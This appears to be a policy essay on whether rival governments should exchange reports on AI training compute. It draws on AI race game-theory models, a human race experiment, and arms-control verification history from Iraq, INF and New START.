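How a rival could use the stolen methods depends on its own position. Lohn thinks Chinese companies are mainly competing to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses, while American companies are trying to build the most capable models at any cost. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency matters most for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest benchmark score fell 50-fold over the period they studied. The secrets behind a cheap American model could therefore be more useful to a Chinese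 company than those behind a frontier model it lacks the chips to reproduce. If a method's advantage grows with scale, a rival with a smaller cluster would also gain less from it.

Knowing that a capability is achievable can help a rival even if it steals nothing. MIRI gives this as one reason catch-up may be so fast: once one company reaches a new level, others know they can do the same and are more willing to pay for the attempt. Most of that knowledge comes from the model's release. A compute report might add that the lab used only a fifth of the expected compute, which could persuade a rival to try a project it had dismissed as unaffordable. The report could also save the rival from copying an expensive approach after the leader has found a cheaper one.

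Reports over several years would show how fast a country's labs were improving as well as where they stood. Tadepalli's model suggests that the rate of improvement could matter a great deal to a government's long-term plans. In 49% of his simulations, AI systems that do AI research accelerate progress without additional chips or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs combined. The acceleration never happens in simulations where efficiency improves slowest, but it happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

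Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't a real probability. His model also depends mainly on how cheaply labs can run their AI researchers, which a report on training compute doesn't measure. But a government that took the possibility seriously would want any data it could get on frontier labs' efficiency, and a long series of compute reports would help.

### The American reaction to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's disclosure of its training cost is the closest thing to a test of how a rival government responds to such a figure. The company published its $5.6 million estimate for V3 at the end of 2024. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry and welcomed the prospect of building AI for less money.

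A claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done so much with so few resources was enough to make investors and the president question how much American companies were spending, whether or not they understood its methods. Knowing that a lab is efficient can therefore have large effects even when the reader doesn't know how it became efficient.

But the timing suggests that the cost figure didn't cause this reaction by itself, since it had been public for a month before the market fell. During that month, DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's o1 and an app that became very popular. DeepSeek had also published V3's weights and a detailed account of its methods, so American labs learned about the compute savings and how DeepSeek had achieved them at the same time. The episode doesn't show how Washington would have responded to a confidential report containing only the total.

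The episode does show how easily readers misinterpret a figure for one run. Many people compared the $5.6 million with American companies' entire budgets, although it covered only V3's training. A government that received the same figure in an official report could make the same mistake unless its analysts knew what it covered.

American attention has since turned to how Chinese labs achieve their results. According to Lohn, senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which is aimed at distillation, in April 2026. He doubts that the bill is strong enough to deter model theft, and says it isn't clear that existing law prohibits distillation. Legislators worried about distillation care less about a Chinese lab's compute total than about whose model the lab learned from.

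People in Washington can misread American labs too. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a commentary written soon after GPT-5's release, rates the model as the best of its kind and criticizes people there for quickly deciding that it was a failure and that AI wouldn't improve much more. This is one writer's impression of the mood there. But if officials in Beijing had held the same view, a truthful report that GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5 would probably have strengthened it.

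## Whether knowing a rival's position calms or speeds a race

A report that corrects a government's estimate of its rival may change how hard that government pushes its own labs. The direction of the change depends partly on whether the estimate was too high or too low. Suppose an American lab reports a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials in Beijing who had feared 2 × 10^27 would be relieved and might cancel an emergency program, while officials who had assumed 10^26 would be alarmed.

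*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the United States both overestimated and underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite program and gave its own a low priority until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, and had a satellite in orbit four months later.

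The missile case is weaker evidence for disclosure than it looks, because the United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth. By 1965, four years later, it had more than 1,000.

Learning that a rival is less advanced than expected can also speed up a race. A government that thought it was hopelessly behind might find that it is only slightly behind and decide to compete after all. Its reaction then depends on the size of the gap as well as on whether it had overestimated or underestimated that gap.

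### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The "enmity" e runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

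The model has three information conditions: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Governments are closest to knowing only their own, since they can question their own labs, and an exchange of reports would move them toward knowing everyone's. In each condition, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. With two teams, the winner's safety level, which can't exceed 1, is:

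- µ / 2e if nobody's capability is known
- the winner's capability / (1 + e) if each team knows only its own
- the winner's lead in capability / e if everyone's capability is public

The last of these is why disclosure can be dangerous. When the lead is small, the weaker team could win by giving up a little safety, so the stronger team has to give up nearly all of its own to stay ahead. A team with a large lead can be careful, because the weaker team can't catch up without taking more risk than it would accept.

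In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8 and each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If they see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. But if their capabilities are 1.6 and 0.5, disclosure cuts the risk from 20% to zero.

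With these values, disclosure makes the race more dangerous whenever the weaker team has more than half the stronger team's capability, which happens half the time. The increases in risk are larger on average than the reductions because a leader can't be more than completely safe. For n teams whose capabilities are public, and with µ at least as large as e, the average risk is:

risk = 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n)

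For two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, this gives a risk of 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, or about 42%. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If neither knows anything, it is zero. The formulas give quite different results for other values.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if nobody's capability is known | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
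| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disclosure makes the race safer in the third row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners helps a team a lot relative to being more capable. In the last row, five teams are already racing so hard that disclosure adds only half a percentage point to the risk. Exchanging reports might therefore matter less than the two-team case suggests if the contest is among several American and Chinese labs rather than two governments.

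Enmity has a larger effect than disclosure in the first two rows. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half to causes that every firm valued as highly as its own success, effective enmity would halve. With µ = 2, the risk would then be 23% even with full disclosure, compared with 33% for two fully hostile teams that keep their capabilities secret. In this model, governments that agreed to share the benefits of AI could more than offset the danger of showing each other their positions.

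### How much a small lead is worth

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding luck. They call a team's capability minus its safety its performance, and the chance that it wins against a single rival is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A team with a performance lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20.

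When decisiveness (m) is low, cutting corners gains a team little, so teams are more careful whatever they know. As m falls, safety improves fastest when capabilities are public, because the most dangerous public races are between nearly equal teams, whose chances of winning depend most on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure raises the risk only when decisiveness is high. In their illustration, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, disclosure starts to raise the risk at m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

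Disclosure needn't add much risk, even in a very decisive race. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe the extreme case, in which the better performer always wins. For the same values, these formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not capabilities are public.

Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify. They expect it to be high when developers can see how their efforts will turn into results, as when a new technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI partly fits, since compute has explained most of the differences in performance among the best models. But GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute, and Chinese labs have usually matched American models within months. A small lead may therefore do little to determine who wins, in which case disclosure would be safer than Armstrong and colleagues' model implies.

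A wide gap also doesn't always calm the side that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize that work as finding that a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A report showing that one country was far ahead might reassure the leader and make a hostile laggard more reckless.

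### Detecting a broken slowdown

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety only once. Two papers from 2026 model firms over time, so each firm can respond to what it sees the other do. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down in this way without government intervention. They suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

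Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger until a firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so each is tempted to run ahead.

The firms can sustain a slowdown if each will start racing when it sees the other break the agreement. But suppose that a new model stays inside the lab for a time L before anyone else sees it, as GPT-4 did for six months. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can then build up a lead before its rival responds:

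undetected lead = L × (1 − g)

If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. It keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. A longer lag increases the gain from cheating, so the slowdown fails if the lag exceeds some maximum.

As a hypothetical example, suppose firms discount future profits at 30% a year, g is one half, and developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 60% a year while lowering its rival's at 40% a year. The longest lag at which a slowdown can hold then depends on how dangerous it is for development to get ahead of safety.

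| Annual rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows a slowdown |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None: firms race even if they see everything at once |
| 12% | About 6 months |
| 15% | About 15 months |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

Seeing a rival's position matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms race anyway when the danger is small and have enough reason to hold back without watching each other when it is large. The firms may still race however short the delay in disclosure, so faster disclosure makes a slowdown possible but doesn't ensure it.

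Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag. Reports could also shorten it, though a quarterly report might not reveal a run until three and a half months after it began. OpenAI took 22 days to disclose that it had resumed training, which would be short enough in every row of the table except the first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider a different promise, to stop for good. Two firms advance at the same speed, and at some point each would rather stop, but only if the other does too. When one stops, the other finds out after a random delay. In the paper's worked example, if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, both firms may keep racing until disaster, because a firm that stopped would lose too much before its rival noticed and followed. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually. Once detection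 is fast enough, how far they overshoot the point where both would rather stop shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Faster detection can also make firms less likely to stop when they distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If detection is slow, they might still stop together on a known date, because a firm that waited for proof would keep racing long after the other had stopped. Faster detection shortens that delay, so both wait for proof and neither stops. If detection is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, expecting a willing rival to follow quickly.

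With the paper's numbers and a time unit of one year, the firms could stop together if the average delay were three years. Cutting the delay to one year would make them race until disaster, and they could stop again only if it fell below seven months. The example assumes an extremely high rate of disaster, so these durations aren't forecasts. But they show why two distrustful governments couldn't assume that every improvement in monitoring would help them.

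### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each player acting as a company. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, which the two split if they tied.

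A player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The results on competition come from later, exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation.

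The clearest result was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival did. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the other had chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind encourages risk-taking, is smaller and less certain. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level with the rival would therefore have about a 57% chance when one step behind. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also depended on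 what both players had just done. After a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, being further ahead slightly increased the odds that the player would choose Unsafe again.

A more basic limitation for decisions about disclosure is that every participant could see the other's choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout, so the experiment had no comparison group of players who couldn't see their rival. Its comparison of players who were ahead with players who were behind suggests how a government might react to learning that it was behind, but doesn't show whether it would have been more careful if it hadn't known.

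### From the models to governments

All of this work assumes that a rival can observe progress, stopping or risky choices directly, but a training-run report mostly shows inputs. Suppose an American lab reports twice as much compute as its closest Chinese competitor, and Beijing thinks the American lab could be anywhere from a third to three times as efficient. The American lab's effective compute could then be anywhere from two-thirds to six times its competitor's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, those two extremes lead to opposite choices about safety. The report would leave Beijing somewhere between knowing only its own position and knowing both.

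Partial knowledge could be worse than full knowledge or none. If officials treated compute as a measure of capability, they might mistake a wide gap for a close race, or the reverse. The models don't cover this case, because their players learn either the truth or nothing.

A government may also doubt what it reads. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped that the United States would see that it was far behind and give up. But he never proved the claim, and the Americans raced to catch up. A government that exaggerated its labs' compute to discourage a rival could also cause that rival to speed up.

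Governments also have less direct control than the players in these models, who choose their own level of safety. Labs make most of those choices, and governments influence them through money, chips and regulation. That could slow a government's reaction to a report, since officials might discuss it for months before acting. It could also make the reaction harder to reverse, as when the American missile program kept growing after 1961. Experiments in which online participants decide alone and play for small sums are a poor guide to either possibility.

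The report fields that matter differ from one model to the next.

| Work | What each side observes | Closest fields in a report |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The rival's capability | Total operations; test results for unreleased models |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The rival's capability, with luck affecting who wins | The same fields over several runs, to judge how reliably compute produces better models |
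| Fudenberg and Koh, on slowing down | The rival's internal progress, after a lag | Start and completion dates; test results for unreleased models |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Whether the rival has stopped | The times at which large jobs stop and restart |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The rival's last choice and its position | Total operations; records of safety testing |

Total operations and test results are the fields most likely to show two governments that they are nearly level, which is when disclosure is most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Start and stop times reveal less about who is ahead and are more useful for enforcing a slowdown. Two governments that had agreed to slow down could therefore begin by exchanging frequent notices of when large jobs start and stop, without totals or test results. They would also have to leave out the size of the cluster, because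 a reader could combine it with the dates to estimate total operations. Without a slowdown to enforce, the same notices would do much less to calm a race, and each side would mainly learn from them that the other's next model was coming.

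## Why states refuse disclosure that would reassure them

Two governments may both want a slowdown and still refuse to exchange the records that would prove they were keeping to it. Similarly, rivals spend huge sums to match each other's weapons and rarely agree to buy less, even though they could often do so and be just as secure.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse disclosure because a rival who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see how to win a war or an arms race. They call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

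### The two limits on monitoring

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm and another watches it, though the results are similar when both can arm. The watching state can catch some cheating with its own satellites and spies. The other state can make cheating easier to catch by admitting inspectors, allowing aerial surveillance, or reporting information about itself. Sending a rival government a report on a training run would be an example of the last.

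Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to cheat in a given period. A deal is viable only if some level of monitoring satisfies:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

If transparency is below τ_min, the watched state would cheat. Above τ_max, the watching state would learn so much that it would rather attack or race than keep the deal. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no deal is viable. The upper limit matters only when a deal needs the watched state's cooperation. If satellites and spies alone provide enough transparency to reach τ_min, the watched state doesn't have to reveal anything extra.

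The lower limit comes from comparing what a cheater stands to gain and lose. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the watched state complies if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within the period, k is its cost, and G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one who gets caught. S is the largest reward for compliance possible under the deal. The cheater loses that reward if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the effort fails and monitoring detects it.

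Suppose that a secret effort costs 1 unit, has a 25% chance of success and would gain the cheater 20 units, and that the deal can offer a reward of 8 units. The expected gain from cheating is 0.25 × 20 − 1 = 4 units, and the expected loss is 2 + 6τ, where τ is the share of attempts that monitoring catches. Monitoring therefore has to catch at least a third of attempts to deter cheating. If success were worth 30 units, it would have to catch three-quarters. A country that could secretly train a decisive AI model would therefore have to accept much closer monitoring than one that could gain only a few weeks.

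To find the upper limit on monitoring, τ_max, suppose the two states are dividing 100 units and the watched state could secure 36 by throwing out the inspectors and arming openly. Both states can then do better by keeping the deal only if the watching state could get no more than the other 64 by attacking or racing. If it could get 56 without inspections, and inspections add 16τ, τ_max is 50%, so any level of monitoring between a third and a half would work. But if the inspectors would also see many other secrets, and inspections add 40τ, τ_max falls to 20%. There is then no deal, because the monitoring needed is at least a third.

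These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the second limit matters so much. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gave the watching state no advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. τ_max depends largely on what else a state keeps in the places inspectors have to visit, or what else a reader could infer from its reports. This is a further reason to leave labs' security arrangements and red-team results out of an exchange.

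### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to check that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, although it planned to resume the programs once sanctions ended. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved it had disarmed and the United States had lifted sanctions and not invaded.

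American intelligence couldn't have established this by itself. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before the war, and learned about other hidden work only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 it was relying mostly on presumption. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, analysts gave little weight to a lack of evidence.

Inspectors would have had to go almost everywhere, including Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security, so interviews with its staff could have revealed to a plotter how to reach him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

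Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing the danger to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A government that refused to hand over reports on its AI labs could face the same suspicion, even if it had obeyed every limit.

Iraq also shows the weakness of relying on a neutral body. The inspectors worked for the United Nations and in theory could have told Washington only whether Iraq was complying. Once American spies had joined the teams, Iraq had little assurance that Washington would learn nothing more.

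### Between the wars and during the Cold War

The Washington and London naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the great powers' large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it long before it was ready. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country could call up conscripts quickly or turn an aircraft factory over to bombers, and other governments could not be sure of noticing without inspections.

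Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had known, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government whose labs had fallen behind would have a similar reason to avoid reporting their training runs.

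The United States and the Soviet Union both recognized the problem early. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but increase the risk to American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Satellites then improved enough to count missile silos, and the two countries reached SALT I, their first strategic arms agreement, without inspections.

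The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspections because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could be moved at night. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It later realized it couldn't accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have been allowed into its most sensitive factories. In the second round, it asked for close inspection of a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their own generals' secrecy was mainly an attempt to hide waste and incompetence.

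| Case | Could rivals check compliance alone? | Did inspections seem safe enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | No | No deal |
| Large warships between the wars | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | No | No | No deal |
| SALT I | Yes | Not needed | Agreement without inspections |
| INF, first round | No | No | No deal |
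| INF, second round | No | Yes, after a redesign | Treaty with inspections |

The cases fit the theory well, but they are a weaker test than they appear to be in the table. Much of the evidence for how dangerous inspections seemed comes from officials' own statements, and officials who disliked a treaty for other reasons could always object that it would expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show that the trade-off caused that spending.

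Politics explains part of the INF case too. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that rivals are more likely to try an agreement when domestic upheaval makes them less sure how the other will behave. Before 1987, each superpower was confident that the other would cheat. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and President Reagan's troubles at home made both less certain, so a treaty with strict monitoring became worth the risk. On this view, a government might change its mind about disclosure even if the technology and the secrets stayed the same.

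### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman has also worked with Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are harder to limit than others. They base their argument about AI on two variables in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a civilian nuclear plant can make material for a bomb. When the two uses look alike, a rival has to watch more closely, which raises τ_min.

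The second factor is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear plants are few and mostly separate from the rest of the military and economy, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who examines widely used software could learn about many weapons and products that the agreement doesn't cover. Greater integration therefore lowers τ_max.

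| | Used in a few places | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian use** | Missiles in silos: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on spies, satellites or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian use** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, armed drones: the "dead zone" |

For some technologies, a rival needs such close inspections to verify compliance that the inspected state can't safely allow them. The only major treaty covering such a technology, the ban on biological weapons, still has no standing inspection system.

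A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart. In the 1960s, the rockets that launched satellites looked much like those that carried warheads and used similar launch pads. The superpowers then put their missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, and kept launching satellites from above ground. This made missiles easier to identify, although nobody did it to help arms control. It may therefore have helped SALT I as much as better reconnaissance satellites did.

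### Where AI compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because its inspectors would probably need to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. This argument against inspecting models applies less clearly to a limit on compute, and how far it applies there depends on whether inspectors count chips or examine the work the chips do.

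A limit on a country's total number of AI chips would resemble a limit on warships. It would cover civilian and military chips alike, so inspectors would have to find the chips but not tell them apart. Large data centers are easy to see from space, but individual chips are much easier to hide than battleships. Smugglers have taken an unknown number of chips to China, whereas the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship before long. A complete count would also have to include chips at military and intelligence sites, the ones governments would least want to list.

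Chip workloads fall much nearer the dead zone, because training can look like running a model for customers, and one cluster may do both civilian and military jobs. An inspector who needed the code and data to be certain which job was running could also learn about all the others.

A report that gives only the total computing operations used in each large training run reveals little by itself, but a rival that doubts the total may demand the code and data too.

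A high threshold would help by limiting inspections to the largest training runs. Few companies carry these out, so inspectors would have relatively few sites to visit, and monitoring a very common technology would become more like monitoring a rare one. But those sites would also hold the most valuable models and methods, so each visit would risk revealing more.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on arms-control technology, distinguishes secrets that are only near the evidence inspectors need from secrets that are themselves the evidence. A radar that an inspector sees on the way to a missile is the first kind, and better equipment can screen such secrets out, as the sensor at the INF factory did. The locations of a state's bases are the second kind when a treaty requires the state to show them. Its rival then gets a list of targets, and no equipment can prevent that.

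Whether a rival needs to know a lab's compute total depends on the agreement. If the agreement limits the number of operations in a training run, the rival needs only trustworthy confirmation that the run stayed below the limit, not the exact number. If the agreement requires labs to announce large runs in advance, the announcement itself contains the information the rival most wants.

### Nuclear data that rivals did exchange

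Nuclear treaties provide the strongest evidence that rivals can share sensitive facts. The United States and Russia exchanged data under the START treaty from 1994 to 2009 and then under New START, which took effect in 2011. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes a database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons the treaty covered.

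Each side updated its data twice a year. The data included the number of warheads on each deployed missile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says was a first for any arms control treaty. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. The two sides also notified each other of movements, such as when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country, as the Arms Control Association reported in 2011. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year to check the data.

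Under START and New START, the United States and Russia told each other more about their nuclear forces than they told their own citizens, which is the opposite of how AI labs treat foreign governments today. The detailed START data stayed classified and the governments published only totals, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* explains. They also published totals under New START. One U.S. State Department table lists 822 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States and 516 for Russia.

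The United States and Russia both accepted the treaty's data exchange knowing that their data had intelligence value to the other side. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes one assessment that, from an intelligence perspective alone, the United States was better off with the treaty. Russia presumably also learned things it wanted to know.

Satellites had already found the silos and bomber bases, so listing them in nuclear arms control declarations revealed little. Knowing how many warheads a submarine carried didn't help anyone find it at sea. A more accurate missile count didn't change either side's ability to destroy the other after absorbing an attack. The data also didn't show how to build a better warhead. A report on a training run, however, might help a rival improve its own models if it showed that a cheaper method worked.

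The exchanges also covered only what the limits required. START limited how much weight missiles could carry, so the two sides exchanged recordings of the measurements missiles transmitted during every test flight. New START had no such limit, and the two sides exchanged recordings from no more than five launches a year. These recordings are the nearest nuclear equivalent of a training-run report because they describe how a system performed, whereas the database of missiles and bases is more like a list of chips and data centers.

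*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* reports that US and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and that both governments quietly accepted this. Some espionage was evidently tolerable when neither side could use it to gain a decisive advantage, but not in Iraq, where the leader feared for his life.

### How the exchange ended

Russia and the United States were still exchanging notifications in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. In early 2023, a year after the invasion, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and stopped the data exchanges. He demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine before Russia resumed them. The United States responded by withholding its own data updates, notifications, missile test data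 and access for inspectors.

Russia had tolerated the data exchange for 12 years. As far as the public record shows, it stopped the exchange to put pressure on the United States over a war, not because the data had revealed too much. An exchange of AI reports could end the same way, in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, and each side would keep whatever it had already learned.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes how the State Department, after losing the data, used satellites and other intelligence to conclude that Russia hadn't gone far above the limits. For 2024, the department thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly. The exchange had therefore been most useful for showing whether Russia was slightly above or below a limit. Estimates of a closed lab's training compute are much less certain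 than these, so losing an exchange of AI reports could matter more.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* gave a more hopeful account, citing reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking. The United States and Russia, the world's most experienced partners in exchanging military data, no longer have a treaty that requires it.

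### Disagreements about AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should try to keep military AI recognizable instead of trying to limit AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or meet special safety standards. Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

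The proposal doesn't fully escape the trade-off. The cartel would audit military systems and monitor the sites where developers build them, which are among the most sensitive a country has. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a footnote that a cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought limited gains, and the rules didn't expose damaging corporate information. Under those conditions, a limit on training compute might be viable too.

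They also assume that the public will quickly learn about major AI advances, because companies have commercial reasons to announce them. That was a fair assumption about products, but labs can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The longer these delays, the easier it is to keep a lead secret, and the more a report on training would reveal.

Other contributors to the RAND collection see more value in openness. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how advanced anyone else's AI is, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage considers speed the danger, because it encourages companies to neglect safety, and calls for common standards and verification. Karl Mueller lists transparency among the ways to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack AI facilities. But he warns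 that sharing technology and being open about its development, including where data centers are located, would also make an attack easier.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies the theory to training runs. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every run above a certain size in advance and to let a joint technical body monitor it. He places large-scale compute between missile silos and biotechnology because a big cluster is a visible industrial site but may serve companies, spies and soldiers at once.

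Daley disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the cartel, about how easy AI hardware is to control. Vaynman and Volpe believe AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialized factories, while Daley thinks its dependence on a concentrated chip supply chain helps monitoring. Daley has the better case on chips, since Huawei still produces far less AI compute than Nvidia. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger for models, because Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones despite the chip restrictions.

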